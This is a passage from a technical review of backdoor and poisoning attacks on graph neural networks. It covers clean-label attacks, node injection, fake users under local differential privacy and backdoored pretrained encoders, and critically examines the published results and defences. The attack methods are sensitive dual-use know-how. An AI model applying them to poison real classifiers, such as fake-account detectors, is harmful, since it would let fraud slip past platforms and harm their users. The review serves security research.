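The relabelled account's label contradicts what the model has learned, so the model can fit it only by using the trigger. The model already gives the genuine account's correct label a probability of 0.88, which leaves little error for the trigger to reduce. The initial gradient is larger for the relabelled account by a factor of $e^w$, which is 7.4 here and would be 55 with $w=4$, so a better classifier is harder to attack with correctly labelled samples.

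In real training, $w$ also changes, which widens the gap. Relabelled fake accounts push $w$ down, making it easier for the trigger to outweigh the natural feature, while triggered genuine accounts push it up.

### Does the problem arise in graph classification?

Xu and Picek expected clean-label poisoning to be difficult, because research on images had found it ineffective without further changes. On graphs, the simplest version worked. They put the basic attack's default random subgraph into target-class molecules at a poisoning rate of 10%. (It isn't clear whether this is 10% of the training set or of the target class.)

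| | ASR | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG, GCN | 87.8% | 0.2 points |
| MUTAG, GIN | 84.9% | 2.2 points |
| NCI1, GCN | 98.5% | 0.9 points |
| NCI1, GIN | 97.6% | 1.0 point |

Xu and Picek suggest that a GNN learns every subgraph that helps identify a class, including ones it doesn't need. But they report no ASR for an unpoisoned model given the same triggers. A dense cluster of atoms is so unusual in a molecule that a clean classifier might often assign molecules containing one to the target class anyway. Wang and colleagues measured an ASR of only 73% for a fixed random subgraph on NCI1, also with a GCN and a 10% poisoning rate but with changed labels. Correct labels are unlikely to make the attack 25 points stronger, so some other difference between the experiments probably matters more.

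*Boosting clean label backdoor attacks on graph classification*, from the Beijing Institute of Technology, reaches the opposite conclusion from Xu and Picek. It argues that the trigger competes with natural features to explain the same label, and usually loses. On NCI1, with a GCN and a poisoning rate of 10%, the ASR rose as the trigger grew from 10% to 50% of the average graph size. This fits the argument, although larger triggers also change more of the test graph and could cause more errors even in a clean model.

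### Weaker natural features

Based on the two-input model, accounts whose natural features fit their label badly seem to be good targets for poisoning. A genuine account with $x=-0.5$ has $p=0.27$, so its initial gradient on $v$ is −0.73, six times that of a typical genuine account. This is a good reason to choose samples that the model classifies with low confidence or often forgets, as the Beijing paper does.

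An attacker could also weaken the natural features. The Beijing paper tried this by flipping edges to increase the model's loss on the correct label, then inserting the trigger. The ASR fell sharply, but when the test graphs also had the flipped edges, it recovered to slightly above its level with the trigger alone. The GNN had apparently learned the flipped edges as part of the trigger, so the attacker would have to reproduce them at test time.

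The paper's own attack instead spreads the trigger's nodes across the graph. It starts from a node with the fewest edges, then repeatedly adds the node farthest from its nearest chosen node. This is a fast approximation, since finding the most widely separated set exactly would take too long on large graphs. Spreading the nodes lets the trigger affect several parts of the graph through message passing and disturb more of the natural structure.

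The trigger's edges also join these distant nodes directly, so atoms from opposite ends of a molecule can become neighbours. Real molecules rarely have such shortcuts, which may be easier for a GNN to learn than a dense patch in one place, but also easier for a chemist to spot. The paper reports higher ASRs than earlier methods on NCI1, NCI109, Mutagenicity and ENZYMES, with little loss of clean accuracy.

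Other clean-label attacks on graph classification change the trigger. *A Semantic and Clean-label Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks* uses a naturally occurring kind of node as the trigger instead of inserting a dense subgraph. DPSBA, from *Stealthy Yet Effective*, learns triggers that resemble the rest of the data.

### Raising confidence in the target class

In *Clean-Label Graph Backdoor Attack in the Node Classification Task*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose CGBA, whose trigger is a fixed set of feature values. They call it the first clean-label attack on node classification, but *PerCBA*, by Yang, Li and colleagues, and *A clean-label graph backdoor attack method in node classification task* (2024) had already proposed others.

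CGBA trains a surrogate GCN on clean data and picks the target-class nodes with the lowest confidence, preferring those with few edges. An explanation method then finds the 5% of features that matter most to the predictions for these nodes. CGBA optimizes the values of those features to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the target class. Two penalties keep each altered node similar to its neighbours and to its original features.

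The table gives the results on a GCN with 2% of the training nodes poisoned on Cora and CiteSeer and 1% on Pubmed. The comparison attack puts random feature values into randomly chosen nodes.

| | Poisoned nodes (approx.) | Accuracy without poisoning | Clean accuracy with CGBA | ASR, random trigger | ASR, CGBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 38 | 86.4% | 86.2% | 62% | 99% |
| CiteSeer | 47 | 75.8% | 75.4% | 41% | 99% |
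| Pubmed | 138 | 87.0% | 87.1% | 47% | 97% |

Xia and colleagues say that higher confidence ties the trigger more closely to the target class. But by the gradient argument, higher confidence should weaken that tie, because the more confident the model is in a poisoned node's label, the less it learns from that node. The high attack success rate (ASR) may instead come from the trigger's direct effect on any classifier, poisoned or not. CGBA optimises the trigger against a surrogate trained on clean data, as an evasion attack would.

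The paper does not report the ASR on an unpoisoned victim model, which would show whether poisoning contributes to the attack's success. The ASR on Pubmed did increase as the number of poisoned nodes rose from 30 to 150, so poisoning may contribute. However, CGBA also fits its trigger to the poisoned nodes, and a trigger fitted to more nodes may work better on new ones even without a backdoor.

The comparison with label-changing attacks is also uncertain. UGBA reached ASRs of 90% to 94% on the same three networks, lower than CGBA's, but Xia and colleagues don't say whether UGBA could change labels in these tests.

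### BA-Logic: making the trigger important

Zhang, Ma and Dai restricted several existing attacks to poisoning target-class nodes, with labels unchanged. They did not rerun the original attacks with labels changed, but Dai and colleagues' earlier results for GTA and UGBA allow a rough comparison. The ASRs below are averages over three victim models, which were GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE when labels were changed and GCN, GAT and GIN when they were kept.

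| | Poisoned nodes (changed / kept) | GTA, labels changed | GTA, labels kept | UGBA, labels changed | UGBA, labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 10 / 100 | 90% | 35% | 97% | 68% |
| Pubmed | 40 / 100 | 92% | 41% | 97% | 69% |
| Flickr | 80 / 200 | 89% | 48% | 97% | 68% |
| OGB-arxiv | 160 / 200 | 75% | 36% | 97% | 71% |

Both attacks did much worse with correct labels, even with more poisoned nodes. Adding still more barely helped. On Pubmed, going from 100 to 300 poisoned nodes changed each attack's ASR by at most one point.

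Zhang, Ma and Dai think these attacks fail because the victim model treats the trigger as unimportant. They measured how often trigger nodes were among the three nodes that mattered most to a prediction. On Cora, the figure was 12% for random subgraphs, 21% for GTA, 34% for DPGBA and 42% for UGBA, which is also how the attacks rank by ASR.

#### How it trains the trigger

BA-Logic selects target-class nodes by

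$$U(v)=\big(1-p(y_t\mid v)\big)-\sum_{j}p(y_j\mid v)\log p(y_j\mid v),$$

where $p(y_j\mid v)$ is a clean GCN's probability that node $v$ belongs to class $j$. The first term is large when the GCN doubts the correct label, and the second when it is unsure among all classes. With three classes, probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 (the target class first) give a score of 1.69, while 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 give 0.49.

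A generator like UGBA's then produces a three-node trigger for each host node. BA-Logic measures a node's importance $S$ by how strongly the target-class score responds to small changes in that node's features. For each host, it adds the penalty

$$\max\Big(0,\ T-\Big(\sum_{\text{trigger nodes}}S-\sum_{\text{clean nodes}}S\Big)\Big).$$

The clean nodes are those whose messages reach the host. With $T=32$, a total importance of 50 for the trigger and 30 for the clean nodes gives a penalty of 12. The penalty is zero once the trigger's total exceeds the clean nodes' total by 32.

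In the two-input model, the score $wx+vz$ changes by $v$ per unit of $z$ and by $w$ per unit of $x$. The penalty would push $v$ to exceed $w$ by a margin, which is close to the condition for a successful backdoor. But the attacker cannot set the victim's weights, so BA-Logic uses UGBA's two-level scheme and trains the surrogate on correctly labelled poison instead, in the hope that the victim learns similar weights. The generator's loss also keeps UGBA's two objectives, success on the surrogate and similarity between connected nodes.

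#### Results and remaining cost

With the same numbers of poisoned nodes as the label-preserving attacks above, BA-Logic had average ASRs of 98% on Cora, 97% on Pubmed, nearly 100% on Flickr and 98% on OGB-arxiv. The poisoned GCN's clean accuracy stayed within 1 point of the unpoisoned model's on all four datasets.

Most of the gain seems to come from the trigger. Removing the importance penalty greatly lowered the ASR on both Pubmed and OGB-arxiv. Zhang, Ma and Dai also added BA-Logic's node selection to other attacks. This change added 18 to 29 points for an attack with a one-node trigger, but less than 1 point for UGBA.

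Attacking with correct labels takes more poisoned nodes. On Cora, BA-Logic reached an ASR of 65% with 10 poisoned nodes, whereas UGBA had reached 97% with 10 relabelled nodes. BA-Logic needed 50 nodes to reach 96%. Its main test poisons 100 nodes, which is more than half of the training nodes in the target class, because that class (class 0) has 351 nodes in the whole network and the experiments withhold half of the network's nodes from training. An owner who inspected a few of the class's training nodes would probably come across a trigger. The paper reports no ASR for an unpoisoned model, so part of the 65% with 10 nodes may not depend on the backdoor.

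BA-Logic also attacks graph classification, but its results there are less clear. On NCI1, one table gives an attack success rate of 96% and clean accuracy of 62%, while another gives 94% and 80%.

The paper's theorem adds little support. For a node of class $i$ with $\deg$ edges, it bounds the probability of a successful attack by

$$2d\exp\left(-\frac{\deg\,(1-\gamma)^2\,\lVert\mu_t-\mu_i\rVert_2^2}{2dS_{\max}^2}\right),$$

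where $d$ is the number of features, $\gamma$ the trigger's share of importance, $S_{\max}$ the largest feature value, and $\mu_t$ and $\mu_i$ the average features of the target class and the node's own class. The bound rises with $\gamma$, as the argument requires. But Cora's features are never negative, so the squared distance between the averages is at most $dS_{\max}^2$. With 1,433 features and an average of four edges per node, the bound is at least $2{,}866\,e^{-2}$, or about 388. Any probability satisfies it.

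Zhang, Ma and Dai say that correct labels also help BA-Logic evade RIGBD, which looks for nodes whose predictions change when they lose their triggers. A correctly labelled node should stay in the target class even without its trigger. This can't be the whole explanation, because RIGBD cut the attack success rate of the label-preserving version of UGBA to 0.2% on OGB-arxiv, while BA-Logic's was still 93%.

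### Wrong labels on untouched graphs

*A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only* (Dai and Sun, 2024) considers an attacker who is hired to label training data and can change the labels but not the graph. The attack, CBAG, uses features that already occur in the data as its trigger.

CBAG subtracts each feature's average over all training nodes from its average over the target class. The 5% of features with the largest differences become the trigger. CBAG then finds the nodes of other classes with the highest total for these features and relabels them as the target class. At test time, the attacker sets a node's trigger features to the highest values found in the graph.

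Dai and Sun trained on 20% of each network's nodes and relabelled 5% of those. They compared CBAG with a version that chooses the trigger features at random.

| | Relabelled nodes (approx.) | ASR, random features | ASR, CBAG | Change in clean accuracy, CBAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 27 | 94% | 99.8% | −2.4 points |
| CiteSeer | 33 | 53% | 96.8% | +1.9 points |
| Cora_ML | 28 | 29% | 91.3% | −0.2 points |
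| Pubmed | 197 | 95% | 98.3% | −1.4 points |

CBAG's trigger consists of features typical of the target class, so even a clean model might assign many triggered nodes to that class. Dai and Sun don't report how often this happens, but their tests with fewer relabelled nodes give some indication. On Cora_ML, relabelling 1% of the training nodes, about six, gave an ASR of only 38%, so the false labels probably account for most of the 91% ASR at the higher rate. On CiteSeer, relabelling about seven nodes was enough for an ASR of 82%, and the trigger alone may account for much of that.

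The false labels could look like ordinary labeling errors, since the attacker chooses nodes that already resemble the target class. As with UGBA, their number is harder to hide. On Cora, the target class should have about 36 training nodes, and CBAG adds 27 more, an increase of 75%. The increase is more than 60% on CiteSeer and Cora_ML.

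## Node injection during training and at test time

Unlike a poisoned graph in a dataset, a new node in a shared network sends messages to its neighbors, so it can change the model's predictions for them even if the model never trains on it.

### What a new node changes

Let $A$ and $X$ be the adjacency and feature matrices of a network with $N$ nodes. An attacker who adds $n$ nodes enlarges them to

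$$A'=\begin{bmatrix}A & B^{\top}\\ B & C\end{bmatrix},\qquad X'=\begin{bmatrix}X\\ X_{\text{new}}\end{bmatrix}.$$

The $n \times N$ block $B$ holds the links between new and old nodes, and the block $C$ holds the links among the new nodes. The old block $A$ stays the same.

A dataset of separate graphs fits the same notation if their matrices stand along the diagonal of one large matrix. Adding a graph then means adding a block with $B=0$, so no message ever passes from it to the others. (LiSA also starts with $B=0$, but relies on the platform's link recommender to fill it in.)

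Suppose a GNN layer averages a node's vector with those of its $d$ neighbours, and the result is $h$. If the attacker links one new node with vector $x$ to this node, the average becomes

$$h'=\frac{(d+1)h+x}{d+2}=h+\frac{x-h}{d+2}.$$

The victim's average moves a sixth of the way towards $x$ if the victim has four neighbours, but only about a hundredth of the way if it has 99. To raise one averaged feature by 0.1, the attacker needs a value 0.6 above the current average with four neighbours and 10.1 above it with 99. If every feature is 0 or 1, a single new node cannot raise the average that much for a victim with 99 neighbours.

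In a second layer, the change spreads to the victim's neighbours. A neighbour that also has four neighbours changes by a fifth as much as the victim, or one thirtieth of the original gap.

Dai and colleagues describe the GCN as averaging in this way, but its exact rule gives more weight to new accounts with few links. A GCN weights the message between two nodes by $1/\sqrt{(d_1+1)(d_2+1)}$, where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are their numbers of neighbours. A new node linked only to a victim that previously had $d$ neighbours has a weight of $1/\sqrt{2(d+2)}$, which is 29% if the victim had four neighbours and 7% if it had 99. An attacker who reuses fake accounts needs to register fewer of them, but each has less influence on each victim. If the same new node is linked to 100 victims, its weight for a victim with four other neighbours falls to 4%.

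### Fake accounts in the training graph

*Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* introduced NIPA, which adds nodes before training to make a node classifier less accurate overall. The attacker also labels the new nodes, and the victim trains on them. The injected nodes therefore do damage both through the messages they send and through the false examples they add to the training loss.

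NIPA builds the attack one link at a time. At each step, a program picks a new node, picks any other node to link it to, and sets the new node's label. It learns through Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the total future reward from each choice. The reward depends on how many nodes the classifier gets wrong, and the program receives it both during the attack and at the end.

Choosing the node, partner and label one at a time keeps the search at each step manageable. If an attacker adds 27 nodes to Cora, which has 2,708 nodes and seven classes, there are $27\times 2{,}735\times 7$, or about 517,000, possible combinations. Choosing in turn requires comparing only $27+2{,}735+7=2{,}769$ options. An attacker who does not know the true labels of the unlabelled nodes can instead use the predictions of a classifier trained on the clean graph.

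NIPA's program chooses links and labels, but not features. According to *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022), NIPA derives the features from the labels by a fixed rule of thumb. That paper left NIPA out of its experiments because no code had been released and a test-time version would have needed a redesign. *Black-box Node Injection Attack for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) included NIPA and a variant that takes its features from the paper's own generator.

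In NIPA's setting, the nodes to be classified are already in the graph during training, and the fake accounts are still linked to them when the model makes its predictions. A drop in accuracy therefore combines the effect of training on the poisoned graph with the effect the fake accounts' messages would have on any model. To separate the two, one would have to train a model on the clean graph and test it on the poisoned one.

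### Adding nodes after training

Most later node injection attacks do not change the training data. Two early ones, AFGSM and G-NIA, assume access to the model's internals. TDGIA selects nodes whose position in the network makes them easy to influence, links new nodes to them, and then optimises the new nodes' features. AGIA uses gradients to optimise both the features and the links. None of these attacks needs control over labels, because the model's weights no longer change.

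TIRBA, from *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (July 2026), attacks one target at a time and needs only the model's prediction scores. It first finds the class with the second-highest score for the target, since this is probably the easiest wrong answer to produce. It then averages the features of accessible nodes in that class and steers the new node's features towards this average. After linking the new node to the target, it queries the model and receives a reward if the model's loss on its original prediction rises.

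The table gives the share of target nodes that a GCN misclassified when the attack added one new node and one link per target. It omits GCIA. PGD is a gradient method, and G²A2C is an earlier attack based on reinforcement learning.

| | Cora | CiteSeer | Cora_ML | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 20% | 32% | 22% | 24% |
| Random node | 24% | 37% | 23% | 63% |
| TDGIA | 29% | 41% | 26% | 70% |
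| G²A2C | 33% | 54% | 35% | 81% |
| PGD | 48% | 59% | 52% | 69% |
| TIRBA | 64% | 74% | 59% | 89% |

TIRBA's highest figure is on Pubmed, but a random node alone raises the error rate by 39 points there, compared with 4 on Cora. TIRBA exceeds the random node by 26 points on Pubmed and 40 on Cora. Dilution is unlikely to explain why a random node does more damage on Pubmed, because nodes in the two networks have similar numbers of neighbours on average. The random features may instead lie further from real ones on Pubmed.

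The paper presents TIRBA as choosing features and links together, but with a budget of one link, the new node must connect to the target. These results therefore test only how well TIRBA generates features. The budget also puts TDGIA at a disadvantage, since much of its design concerns which nodes to connect.

TIRBA's features may also be easier to spot than the stated limits imply. The paper limits how many features can be above zero, but it generates each one with a function whose output is always above zero. In practice it penalises the sum of the values instead, and it describes no step that rounds them to 0 or 1. Each feature in Cora records whether a paper contains a particular word, so a node with a value such as 0.3 would be easy to reject.

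### A single node as the trigger

On OGB-arxiv, Dai and colleagues' UGBA had an attack success rate of 83% with a one-node trigger and 99% with a two-node trigger. With edge deletion and label discarding, the rates were 65% and 94%. Triggers larger than two nodes brought no further gain.

*Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks* (Sun, Dai and Wu, 2024) uses a single node as the trigger against models that predict whether two nodes should be linked, such as one a platform might use to recommend friends. The attacker wants the model to predict a link between two unlinked nodes whenever both are connected to the trigger node.

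The attack assumes that every feature is 0 or 1. It counts how often each feature occurs in the network and gives the trigger node the rarest ones. It then picks unlinked pairs of nodes that have few features, connects the trigger node to both nodes in each pair, and changes the pair's label to "linked".

| Poisoned pairs on Cora (approx.) | GAE | VGAE | ARGA | ARVGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 95% | 92% | 75% |
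| 27 | 99% | 99% | 98% | 88% |
| 135 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99% | 95% |

The columns are four link prediction models, and each figure is the share of triggered, unlinked pairs that the model predicted to be linked. Sun and colleagues call the middle row a poisoning rate of 1% because they divide the number of pairs by the number of nodes. Dividing the 27 pairs by Cora's 5,429 links instead gives 0.5%.

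An ASR of 95% from five poisoned pairs is suspiciously high. GAE scores a pair by taking the dot product of the two nodes' vectors, and a shared neighbour makes those vectors more alike. If both nodes have four neighbours and the layer takes a plain average, the trigger adds $x/6$ to each vector. The product gains a term $\lVert x\rVert^2/36$, which is never negative. Learned weights can change the size of this term but not its sign. A clean model might therefore predict many of the same links, but Sun and colleagues don't report an ASR for one or say what score counts as a predicted link. Poisoning probably matters more for ARVGA, whose ASR rose by 20 points as the number of poisoned pairs increased.

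The attack beat an earlier one that uses a subgraph trigger, by 99% to 81% for GAE on Cora, although the earlier attack poisoned ten times as many pairs relative to the number of nodes. Sun and colleagues took the earlier attack's figures from its own paper instead of rerunning it. (Their results on CS, one of the other datasets, almost exactly repeat those on CiteSeer at the two highest poisoning rates, which looks like a copying error.)

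A fraudster would also need more than fake accounts, because each poisoned pair consists of two existing nodes that the attacker has to link. On a social network, this means getting two strangers to befriend each other or editing the platform's data. Most node injection attacks are designed to avoid this requirement.

### Comparing a backdoor with test-time injection

Dai and colleagues compared UGBA with TDGIA and AGIA on three defended models. GCN-Prune deletes edges between dissimilar nodes, GNNGuard gives such edges less weight, and RobustGCN is another GNN designed to resist attacks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR).

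| | TDGIA | AGIA | UGBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr, GCN-Prune | 77.01% | 77.22% | 99.91% |
| Flickr, RobustGCN | 78.61% | 78.61% | 99.23% |
| Flickr, GNNGuard | 55.68% | 56.01% | 99.91% |
| OGB-arxiv, GCN-Prune | 66.17% | 66.33% | 94.05% |
| OGB-arxiv, RobustGCN | 73.87% | 74.00% | 95.39% |
| OGB-arxiv, GNNGuard | 42.27% | 42.58% | 96.88% |

UGBA's lead is largest against GNNGuard on OGB-arxiv, at 54 points. But UGBA also alters the training graph and gives 160 nodes false labels, while TDGIA and AGIA attack a model trained on clean data. The table shows how much an attacker gains from access to training data and labels as well as test inputs. It can't show that UGBA generates better nodes, which would require attaching UGBA's triggers to test nodes and classifying them with a model trained on clean data.

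UGBA's similarity penalty is a second advantage, because both GCN-Prune and GNNGuard target dissimilar neighbours. Dai and colleagues describe no similarity constraint in the versions of TDGIA and AGIA they tested.

It is also unclear what counts as a successful attack. UGBA tries to get every target into one chosen class, whereas TDGIA and AGIA usually aim for any wrong answer. If Dai and colleagues counted any wrong answer as a success for TDGIA and AGIA, much of the ASR for those two attacks would be ordinary errors. Undefended models in the same paper misclassify about 54% of clean nodes on Flickr and 35% on OGB-arxiv, so against GNNGuard the two attacks would have added about 2 points to the error rate on Flickr and 7 on OGB-arxiv. If they instead had to get targets into the chosen class, 42% on OGB-arxiv would be a strong result for attacks that never touched the training data.

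On OGB-arxiv, UGBA adds as many as 50,800 nodes at test time, compared with at most 480 during training. Dai and colleagues used a tenth of the network's nodes, about 16,900, as test targets, and each target needs its own trigger of up to three nodes. They do not report how many nodes TDGIA and AGIA added.

### Fake users in privacy-preserving graph learning

Some platforms collect data in a form that makes fake accounts harder to recognise. Under local differential privacy, each user adds random noise to their own data before sending it to the server. A noise mechanism $M$ satisfies this condition with privacy budget $\epsilon$ if, for any two true values $x$ and $x'$ and any report $y$,

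$$\Pr[M(x)=y]\le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(x')=y].$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$, changing a user's true value changes the probability of any given report by a factor of at most about 1.01, so a single report reveals almost nothing. The server averages reports over neighbouring users to cancel out some of the noise, then trains a GNN on the averages.

In *Devil's Hand* (June 2025), He, Sun and colleagues attack this averaging step with fake users, in what they call the first poisoning attack on such systems. Each target user accepts one link from a fake user, who skips the noise mechanism and sends the most extreme values the mechanism could have produced. The fake users have random labels, and they all send non-zero values for the same features so that their effects build up as messages pass between them.

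Stronger privacy allows more extreme reports. In one of the three mechanisms tested, true values lie between −1 and 1, and reports for a single feature lie between $-s$ and $s$, where

$$s=\frac{e^{\epsilon/2}+1}{e^{\epsilon/2}-1}.$$

This limit is about 4 for $\epsilon=1$ and 400 for $\epsilon=0.01$. Honest users also send large values at $\epsilon=0.01$, but these are spread almost evenly over the whole range, so their average square is about a third of the squared limit. A fake user always sends the maximum, which adds about three times as much noise as an honest neighbour does. In one set of tests, accuracy fell by 3% on average with $\epsilon=1$ and by 8.4% with $\epsilon=0.01$.

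The attacker also links fake users to each other to keep the average number of links per user unchanged. On Cora, the default settings give 244 targets and 195 fake users, with about 136 links among the fake users. The fake users equal 7% of the original network, so the attacker would have to register many accounts.

The table shows accuracy on the target nodes before and after the attack, with $\epsilon=0.01$.

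| | Average neighbours | GCN | GraphSAGE | GAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 3.9 | 84.2% → 66.1% | 82.7% → 62.3% | 83.1% → 67.8% |
| CiteSeer | 2.7 | 76.4% → 62.9% | 71.9% → 55.2% | 77.9% → 54.9% |
| Pubmed | 4.5 | 81.4% → 74.3% | 78.5% → 55.0% | 77.7% → 72.2% |
| LastFM | 7.3 | 89.2% → 79.1% | 81.8% → 54.8% | 84.3% → 58.9% |
| Facebook | 15.2 | 89.1% → 81.2% | 83.3% → 73.9% | 83.6% → 73.4% |
| Twitch | 16.2 | 61.2% → 58.4% | 61.8% → 56.5% | 64.3% → 62.3% |

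The two densest networks lost relatively little accuracy, as expected from the neighbour calculation. However, Twitch has only two classes, so it had little accuracy to lose. LastFM doesn't fit the pattern, with losses of over 25 points on two of the models.

He and colleagues tried to find the fake users by checking the similarity of linked users, dividing the network into communities, and clustering the reported features. None of these checks showed a clear difference between fake and honest users. They attribute this to the careful design of the attack, but the privacy noise must also help hide the fake users, because it makes honest users' data look strange too.

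#### A defence based on mutual trust

In September 2026, several of the same researchers proposed a defence called VERITAS. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-But-Verify*, ask each user to rate every other user from 0 to 5, where 0 means "no link" and higher numbers mean more trust. Users add noise to these ratings before sending them. The server then looks for users who consistently rate others much higher than others rate them, and removes them. The idea is that a fake user will claim full trust in its targets, while the targets will give it a low rating. (The printed formula subtracts the ratings in the wrong order, so it would give fake users negative scores.)

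With one in every hundred nodes injected, VERITAS raised accuracy under attack by 4 to 6.5 points on GraphSAGE and GAT. On Cora, accuracy with GraphSAGE rose from 69.2% to 75.7%. After removing suspect nodes, VERITAS also applies two noise-reduction methods, which could improve accuracy even without an attack.

The ratings may not identify many fake users in a sparse network. At the default setting, a user reports a false link to about 3.3% of the people they are not linked to. On Cora, that is about 88 false links, compared with about four real ones. About 88 other users also falsely report a link to that user. The server averages the rating differences over all these reported links. If a fake user has four links to real users, each with the largest expected difference of 4 points, its average shifts by only about 0.09, while random noise alone makes the average vary by about 0.25. The score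 would work much better if the server counted only links that both users report, but the published formula counts links that either user reports.

An attacker who knows about VERITAS could also avoid suspicion by giving its targets a rating of 1. The defence assumes that the targets distrust the attacker's account even though they have just accepted its friend request, which the attack requires them to do.

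### Reach, labels, triggers and further targets

The attacks differ in the access they need and in what an attacker has to do for each new victim.

| | Direct effect on existing nodes | Training labels | Change at test time | Each further target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding poisoned graphs | None | False, or correct in clean-label attacks | Trigger in the test graph | Another trigger |
| NIPA | Through links to new nodes | Chosen for the new nodes | None needed | No choice of target |
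| TDGIA, AGIA, TIRBA | Through links to new nodes | Not needed | New nodes and links | Usually a new search or new queries |
| UGBA | Through links to triggers | False for the poisoned nodes | Trigger attached to the target | Up to three nodes from a trained generator |
| Fake users under local privacy | Through links to new users | Random for the new users | None needed | One more link, before training |

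Once a backdoor is in place, using it takes very little computing time. UGBA took 42 seconds to train on OGB-arxiv and 0.0017 seconds to produce each trigger, so triggers for all 16,900 targets would take about half a minute. TIRBA has to query the victim's model for each target, and a platform could notice or limit those queries. An attack can also be fast per target without a backdoor. G-NIA, for example, trains a network that can generate nodes for new targets without poisoning anything.

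Test-time injection needs fewer fake accounts. TIRBA uses one per target, while UGBA uses up to three, plus those it adds before training. Even with one-node triggers, UGBA would need 160 extra accounts on OGB-arxiv before attacking any target. In return, UGBA lets the attacker choose the label each target receives, which helps a fraudster who needs "genuine" rather than any wrong label, but only if there are more than two classes. The Twitter example has two, so any wrong label for a fake account is "genuine", and the fraudster could get the same result without a backdoor.

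## Backdoors introduced during pretraining

A model owner with few labelled examples often starts from an encoder that somebody else has pretrained, adds a small classifier and trains it on those examples. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor in the encoder before the owner has labelled anything, and the owner will not find it by inspecting the labelled examples.

### How an encoder learns without labels

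An encoder turns each node or graph into a vector, its embedding. The contrastive method GRACE trains an encoder by comparing the embeddings of nodes in two altered copies of a network, or views, which it makes by deleting random edges and hiding random features. Let $u_i$ be the embedding of node $i$ in one view and $u_i'$ its embedding in the other. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Contrastive Backdoor Attacks*, write the loss for node $i$ as

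$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(u_i,u_i')/\tau}}{e^{\text{sim}(u_i,u_i')/\tau}+\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\text{sim}(u_i,u_k')/\tau}},$$

where sim is a similarity measure such as cosine similarity, and a smaller temperature $\tau$ makes differences in similarity count for more.

In a network of three nodes with $\tau=0.5$, node 1 has a loss of 0.34 if its similarity is 0.9 to its other view and 0.1 to each of the other two nodes. If all three similarities are 0.1, the loss is 1.10. Training therefore pulls the two views of a node together and pushes different nodes apart. Nodes with similar features and neighbours still tend to end up close together, because the encoder applies the same weights to all of them. Papers on one subject may form a cluster, and someone with a few labelled papers can train a small classifier to tell the clusters apart.

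### Why there is no label to aim at

A backdoor usually aims to make a model assign label $y$ to inputs containing the trigger, but this goal has no meaning during pretraining. The loss uses no labels, so the attacker cannot insert a false one. The classifier that will divide the embeddings into classes does not exist yet, and it may never distinguish the classes the attacker has in mind.

The attacker can't simply pick a location for triggered inputs either. Rotating all the embeddings together leaves every cosine similarity, and so the loss, unchanged, which means two training runs on the same data could place fake accounts in different directions. An attacker who only supplies data therefore has to tie the trigger to something that moves with the target class, such as real examples of it, while one who has the encoder can compute where those examples lie. Either way, the later classifier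 gives triggered inputs the label it gives that region of the embedding space.

### What the attacker controls

The term "pretraining attack" covers attackers with several different capabilities. For instance, *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (Kuniyilh and Machacy, 2026) reviews both attacks that manipulate the pretraining data and attacks that manipulate model updates.

An attacker who only supplies data can publish it and wait for a trainer to collect it. *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) assumes this attacker, as does one of the three attacks that Zhang, Chen and colleagues present under the name GCBA. An attacker who runs the training can also add terms to the loss. This is the attacker assumed in CrossBA, from *Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning* (Lyu, Qian and colleagues, 2024), and in GFM-BA, from *Towards Effective, Stealthy,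 and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025). An attacker can instead take a finished encoder, alter its weights and publish the altered copy, as in GTA.

| Attack | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs from the later task |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEncoder, CorruptEncoder (images) | Pretraining data | Images from the target class |
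| GCBA, poisoning | Pretraining data | Nodes known to be in the target class |
| CrossBA | Training procedure | Nothing |
| GTA | Finished encoder | A small labelled sample |
| GCBA, crafting | Finished encoder | Unlabelled nodes and a few from the target class |
| GCBA, natural backdoor | Neither data nor encoder | The same as for crafting |
| GFM-BA | Neither data nor encoder, despite full control of pretraining | Feedback on trial triggers |

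### Poisoning only the data

Research on images came first. Contrastive methods for images usually make two views of a picture by cropping random parts of it. In PoisonedEncoder, by Liu and colleagues, an attacker who wants a particular picture of a stop sign classified as a speed limit sign joins it to a picture of a speed limit sign, side by side or one above the other, and posts the combined image where a web crawler will find it. Whenever one crop falls on the stop sign and the other on the speed limit sign, training pulls their embeddings together. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the rest of the pretraining data, the architecture or the loss function.

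PoisonedEncoder has no trigger, and the attacker must choose before pretraining which pictures will be misclassified, so it is not a backdoor attack. CorruptEncoder, another attack from 2022, adds a trigger. Each poisoned image shows an object from the target class and the trigger in separate places on a larger background, so that one crop can contain the object and the other the trigger. Taking both crops from nearby parts of the image defeats the attack.

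#### Edge deletion in place of cropping

GCBA's poisoning attack does something similar with graphs. Its trigger is a single new node with fixed features, which the attacker attaches by default to 10% of the nodes in the target class. On Cora, that would be about 39 of the 2,708 nodes if the seven classes were equal in size. If GRACE deletes edges with probability 0.3 in each of its two views, an edge to the trigger has a 49% chance of remaining in both views, a 42% chance of remaining in only one, and a 9% chance of being deleted from both.

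Zhang, Chen and colleagues consider the last case the most important. The loss then pulls together the embedding of a target-class node with the trigger and the embedding of the same node without it, which looks like the link the attacker wants. But an encoder could satisfy that demand equally well by ignoring the trigger. To test their explanation, they changed how training treats the trigger's edge:

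| Trigger's edge during training | ASR |
|---|---|
| Deleted at random, as usual | 96.2% |
| Always kept in both views | 100% |
| Always kept in one view and deleted in the other | 81.2% |
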